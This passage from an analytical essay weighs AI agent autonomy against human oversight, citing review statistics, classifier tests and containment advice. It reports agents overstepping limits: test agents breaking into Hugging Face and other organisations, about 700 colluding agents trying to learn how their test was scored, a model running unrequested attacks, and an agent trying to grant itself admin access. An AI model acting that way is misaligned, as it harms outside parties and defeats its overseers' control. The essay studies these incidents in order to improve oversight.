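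Mitchell and colleagues argue that AI models make mistakes, and that in a long task one mistake leads to another. In their view, an agent with more access can also do more damage, either by itself or because an outsider has hijacked it. For example, an agent connected to a bank account could empty it. At the first four levels, developers control what code the agent can use, so they can block some of these harms. At the fifth, the agent can create ways around the limits that no developer foresaw. Automation bias also makes people less likely to catch the agent's mistakes. Mitchell and colleagues see no clear benefit that would justify these risks.

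Their best point is the one about unforeseen routes. Hijacking is also a real danger. In tests that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, 5.83 per cent of hijacking attempts succeeded against an OpenAI agent running with automatic review. None of the 720 attempts against each of three Claude models in auto mode succeeded, but Anthropic makes Claude and chose the test, so the results deserve some suspicion.

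The scale is less convincing because it describes how a program runs but covers little of what it can reach. An agent that can write and run any code on a sealed computer may be quite safe, while a third-level agent whose only tool sends payments could ruin its owner. Mitchell and colleagues also list benefits that grow with autonomy, including efficiency and help for disabled people, so their claim of no clear benefit makes most sense for removing the last constraints. Some people want to remove them because they expect artificial general intelligence, AI that could match people at most intellectual work, to be fully autonomous and to help with problems like hunger. Mitchell and colleagues reply that people should keep some control even then. Few companies openly disagree, and the practical dispute is over whether the constraints they rely on will hold.

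### The case for longer independence

An agent that stops every minute to ask for approval needs someone there to answer. Nuro, the driverless-vehicle company, runs research agents overnight and has engineers review the finished code in the morning, which would be impossible if someone had to approve each command. Anthropic says that business customers who use auto mode produce about 25 per cent more code changes than those who do not, though keen developers may be both more productive and quicker to adopt it. Anthropic also reports that, among its own staff, the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. People may have intervened less because the agent's work had improved.

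Speed is a separate argument for letting agents act without asking. It is strongest in computer security, because a defender who waits for approval may lose to an attacker who does not. DARPA, the US defence research agency, prohibited human help in the final of its 2025 AI Cyber Challenge. Ghanem reports that the competing systems found 54 of 63 planted flaws and produced accepted repairs for 68 per cent of those. They also found 18 previously unknown flaws in real software, at an average cost of about $152 per task.

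The contest result is impressive, although about 4 in 10 of the planted flaws still had no accepted repair. It supports letting agents search for flaws and write repairs by themselves. Installing a repair on a live system may deserve a different rule, because a bad repair there could shut down a hospital, a risk that did not exist in the contest.

### What users do

The February 2026 figures from Anthropic show how supervision changes with experience. People with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions approved all actions automatically in about 20 per cent of them. By 750 sessions this had risen to more than 40 per cent. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for newer users. (A turn is the stretch of work between a user's instruction and the agent's next stop.)

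Anthropic concludes that experienced users still oversee agents, but now do so by watching the work and stepping in when necessary. This is plausible, but a turn in which the agent doesn't stop for approval may contain many more actions, giving users more to interrupt. They could therefore interrupt more turns while checking a smaller share of the agent's actions.

The agent also stops by itself. On the most complex tasks it asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than people interrupted it. It stopped most often to offer a choice between approaches (35 per cent of stops), and only 11 per cent of stops were requests for approval. Anthropic calls stops like these an important kind of oversight, so it is odd that auto mode now, in the company's words, "nudges Claude to keep working without stopping for clarifying questions".

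Anthropic also examined almost a million actions by agents that its customers had built. A person seemed to be involved in some way in 73 per cent of them, and 0.8 per cent, or about 8,000, looked irreversible. Claude classified the actions and tended to overestimate human involvement. Outsiders cannot check the underlying data, and the company earns money when people use agents more.

Anthropic argues from these figures that laws should not require a person to approve every action, and should focus on whether people are in a position to monitor and intervene. The experiment with the testers supports dropping the approval requirement. People's ability to monitor and intervene must be measured separately, or a company could meet the standard just by showing that its agent has a stop button.

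### Twice the code, fewer reviewers

Developers can also catch an agent's errors after it has finished. Most teams collect changes into "pull requests", which a colleague can review before the code is merged into the main program. In June 2025 the technology chief of a mid-sized software company set a goal of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026.

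Output rose from 21.2 to 44.3 pull requests a month per active developer, and by the end the company labelled about 90 per cent of them as written by AI. The share merged fell from 91 to 85 per cent, which the researchers regard as roughly flat. The share that reversed an earlier change fell slightly, but review changed a lot.

| Share of pull requests with | Early in the study | By the end |
| --- | --- | --- |
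| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | About 39% | About 21% |
| An automated AI review | About 19% | About 84% |

The total number of pull requests also grew 3.1-fold, so the number that no person reviewed rose about ninefold, since 32 per cent of 3.1 is about nine times 11 per cent of 1. By the same arithmetic, the number with a written human comment rose by about two-thirds, far less than the growth in pull requests.

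The study shows that a company can merge twice as much code per developer, with people examining a smaller share of it, without a sudden rise in reversals. This doesn't establish that human review was useless, because automated review expanded over the same period and may have caught what people missed. A count of reversals also includes only the errors that someone notices and chooses to undo, so it leaves out security holes, service failures and code that will be hard to maintain. The merge rate is an even weaker measure of code quality, because a change is easier to merge when nobody looks at it closely.

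AI may not explain the whole doubling either. He and colleagues compared developers with their coworkers in the same months and attributed an increase of about 1.5 times to AI, though some of their other methods gave smaller estimates. Developers chose when to start using the tools, so this was not a randomised trial. The researchers checked whether people had met the target by splitting their work into smaller pull requests, but the typical pull request had grown.

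Evidence from elsewhere on how often people review AI-written changes is mixed. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), which covers 224 organisations, puts the human review rate at about 80 per cent for changes without signs of AI and typically about 8 points lower for changes with such signs. That gap disappears when the figures are weighted by contributor. For "fleet operators", apparently people who run many agents, the rate fell from about 50 per cent in early 2024 to under 30. In open-source software, *On Autopilot?* (2026) reports that most changes made jointly by people and AI closed without explicit review. But changes from four of the five agents in *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) drew more comments on average than human changes.

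Some teams seem to choose sensibly which of their agents' changes to review. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) found that, in projects that merge some changes without review, 69 per cent of agents' changes to tests were unreviewed, compared with 25 per cent of their bug fixes. A bad test can hide a bug, but it seldom breaks the product directly.

### Agents that left their tests

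The discussion so far concerns agents that mostly did what someone asked. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into systems at the AI company Hugging Face. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, a research group that tests AI models, found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Their main aim seemed to be to learn how the test was scored. Later that month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three outside organisations during misconfigured tests, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026).

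People could not have controlled a group of agents like this by approving each step. One person spending 10 seconds on each message or file would have needed 194 hours. The companies were relying on limits to what the agents could access, and those limits failed.

Both companies then paused some of their work. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a two-week pause in some training of its latest models, with its largest planned run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic stopped external cybersecurity tests and suspended its riskier training for several weeks, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). OpenAI paused training again in September after further incidents, the Associated Press reported in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (2026). OpenAI also shelved the public release of a model that in internal tests had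 not reliably stayed within its authorised scope, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

The pauses show that a company can stop when it wants to, but they are weaker evidence that it will stop in time. The attack on Hugging Face took place from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face made it public on 16 July, and OpenAI did not realise until 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible.

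Everyday products kept moving towards asking users for permission less often. In late October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most Claude apps for individual and team subscribers. By late November, it was the usual default for Claude Code on every type of plan.

### A limit on speed

Some people who work on AI now want to limit what each agent may do and also how fast AI develops, so that testing and containment have time to catch up. In September a researcher, Jacob Coxon, resigned from Anthropic and warned that AI could kill everyone, NDTV reported. In October current and recently departed employees of AI companies told New York's city council about their concerns, according to KSAT's *AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council* (2026).

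Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, proposed three steps in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026): outside evaluators working inside AI companies, agreement within the industry on the pace of progress, and international cooperation. Anthropic committed to the first. Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to match it, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026).

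Others reject a general slowdown. Mark Zuckerberg suggested that it was unnecessary and noted that Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety concerns, ETV Bharat reported in *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). President Trump said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". A slowdown would also delay useful products and medical research, and any company or country that slowed down alone could fall behind its rivals. In February, Anthropic itself had weakened its promise to pause and would now do so only if it had a significant lead over its competitors, according to Transformer's *The end of voluntary pauses* (2026).

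Zuckerberg's reply would be good if each company could reliably recognise when its own model was dangerous. OpenAI took a week to identify its agents, which is a reason to doubt that companies can. Outside evaluators would help whether or not anyone slows down, which makes them the easiest of Amodei's steps to defend. An agreed pace is much harder, because someone has to define it and check that everyone keeps to it.

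### Choosing which limit to use

A company that deploys agents can decide in advance which actions need a person, without waiting for such an agreement. Ghanem suggests five criteria: how much harm an error would do, whether anyone can undo it, how urgent the action is, how easily someone can verify the result, and whether an attacker may be trying to manipulate the agent. The table applies the first three to the shop with the postage problem.

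| Action | Harm if wrong | Can someone undo it? | Can it wait? | Reasonable rule |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correct the calculation in a test copy | Small | Yes | Yes | Act alone |
| Release the correction to the live shop | Moderate | Usually | Yes | Ask once, after the tests pass |
| Refund 10,000 customers | Large | Hardly | Yes | Ask, showing the total and some examples |
| Disconnect a server that is under attack | Moderate | Yes | No | Act, then tell someone |

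If only 0.8 per cent of actions are irreversible, an agent that asked only about those would ask 8 times in every 1,000 actions. People might well read prompts that rare. But the rule depends on software recognising the serious cases, and several individually harmless steps can together cause harm.

Spending and access limits work without a judgement about each action. A $100 budget caps the loss whether the agent makes a mistake or an attacker hijacks it. Claude Code's permission settings determine whether the agent asks first, and a separate sandbox can limit what a command can reach once it runs. Companies often grant too much access because it is convenient, and agents may do the same. At Anthropic, someone asked an agent to set up read-only access to billing records. The agent tried to grant full administrative control, and the classifier stopped it.

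Checkpoints let people decide at the point where their decision can change the most. Claude Code, for example, can research a task and present a plan before editing anything. Anthropic found that users reject 39 per cent of these plans but only 3 per cent of permission prompts. This suggests that people do read the plans, though a plan also gives them more to disagree with. The agent may still depart from the plan, so a long task needs more than one checkpoint.

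Being able to undo an agent's actions easily makes many approval prompts unnecessary and supports what Herrmann calls intervenability. Programmers have a big advantage because their tools keep old versions of the code. Claude Code's classifier also checks for unsaved work before a command that could discard it. But nobody can undo a leaked password or an email that a customer has read.

Teams should probably set up access limits and undo first, because these still work when the person supervising the agent is tired. Approval prompts can then cover the few actions that remain dangerous. A team without access limits or undo should not give an agent much to do, however many prompts it displays.

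### Evidence for loosening a limit

Bosch and colleagues propose that an agent's authority should match the quality of the testing, containment and oversight around it. Too much authority is dangerous, and too little wastes people's time. The researchers have not tested this idea, but it suggests loosening limits on one kind of action at a time.

A company could start by having a person make each decision while it records what the agent would have done. Suppose the agent proposes 30,000 refunds and reviewers who know the right answers find no serious errors. The company can then be about 95 per cent confident that the true rate of serious errors is below 1 in 10,000. At 1,000 refunds a day, that could still mean a serious error as often as every ten days. That rate might be acceptable for $5 refunds that staff can correct, but not for $5,000 payments to strangers.

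Software that replaces a human check should be tested on the same planted errors as the people it replaces, including kinds of error that its makers have not seen. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, did something like this for auto mode. It shared one set of successful attacks with Anthropic, which used them to improve the classifier, and kept another set secret. The improved classifier caught about half of the secret attacks it had missed before. Its overall miss rate fell from 12 to 7 per cent. Those attacks were deliberately difficult, so ordinary use should produce fewer misses.

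Organisations should test containment separately by having outsiders try to get the agent to access something it should not. Staff should also practise undoing a large mistake while someone times them.

A good test result for one model may not carry over to the next. The UK's AI Security Institute tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release, with its cybersecurity safeguards switched off. The model completed an unrequested attack on targets outside its task in 29.2 per cent of simulated runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for an earlier OpenAI model, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026). A company that has loosened a limit for one model should therefore restore it for each new model until that model passes the same tests.
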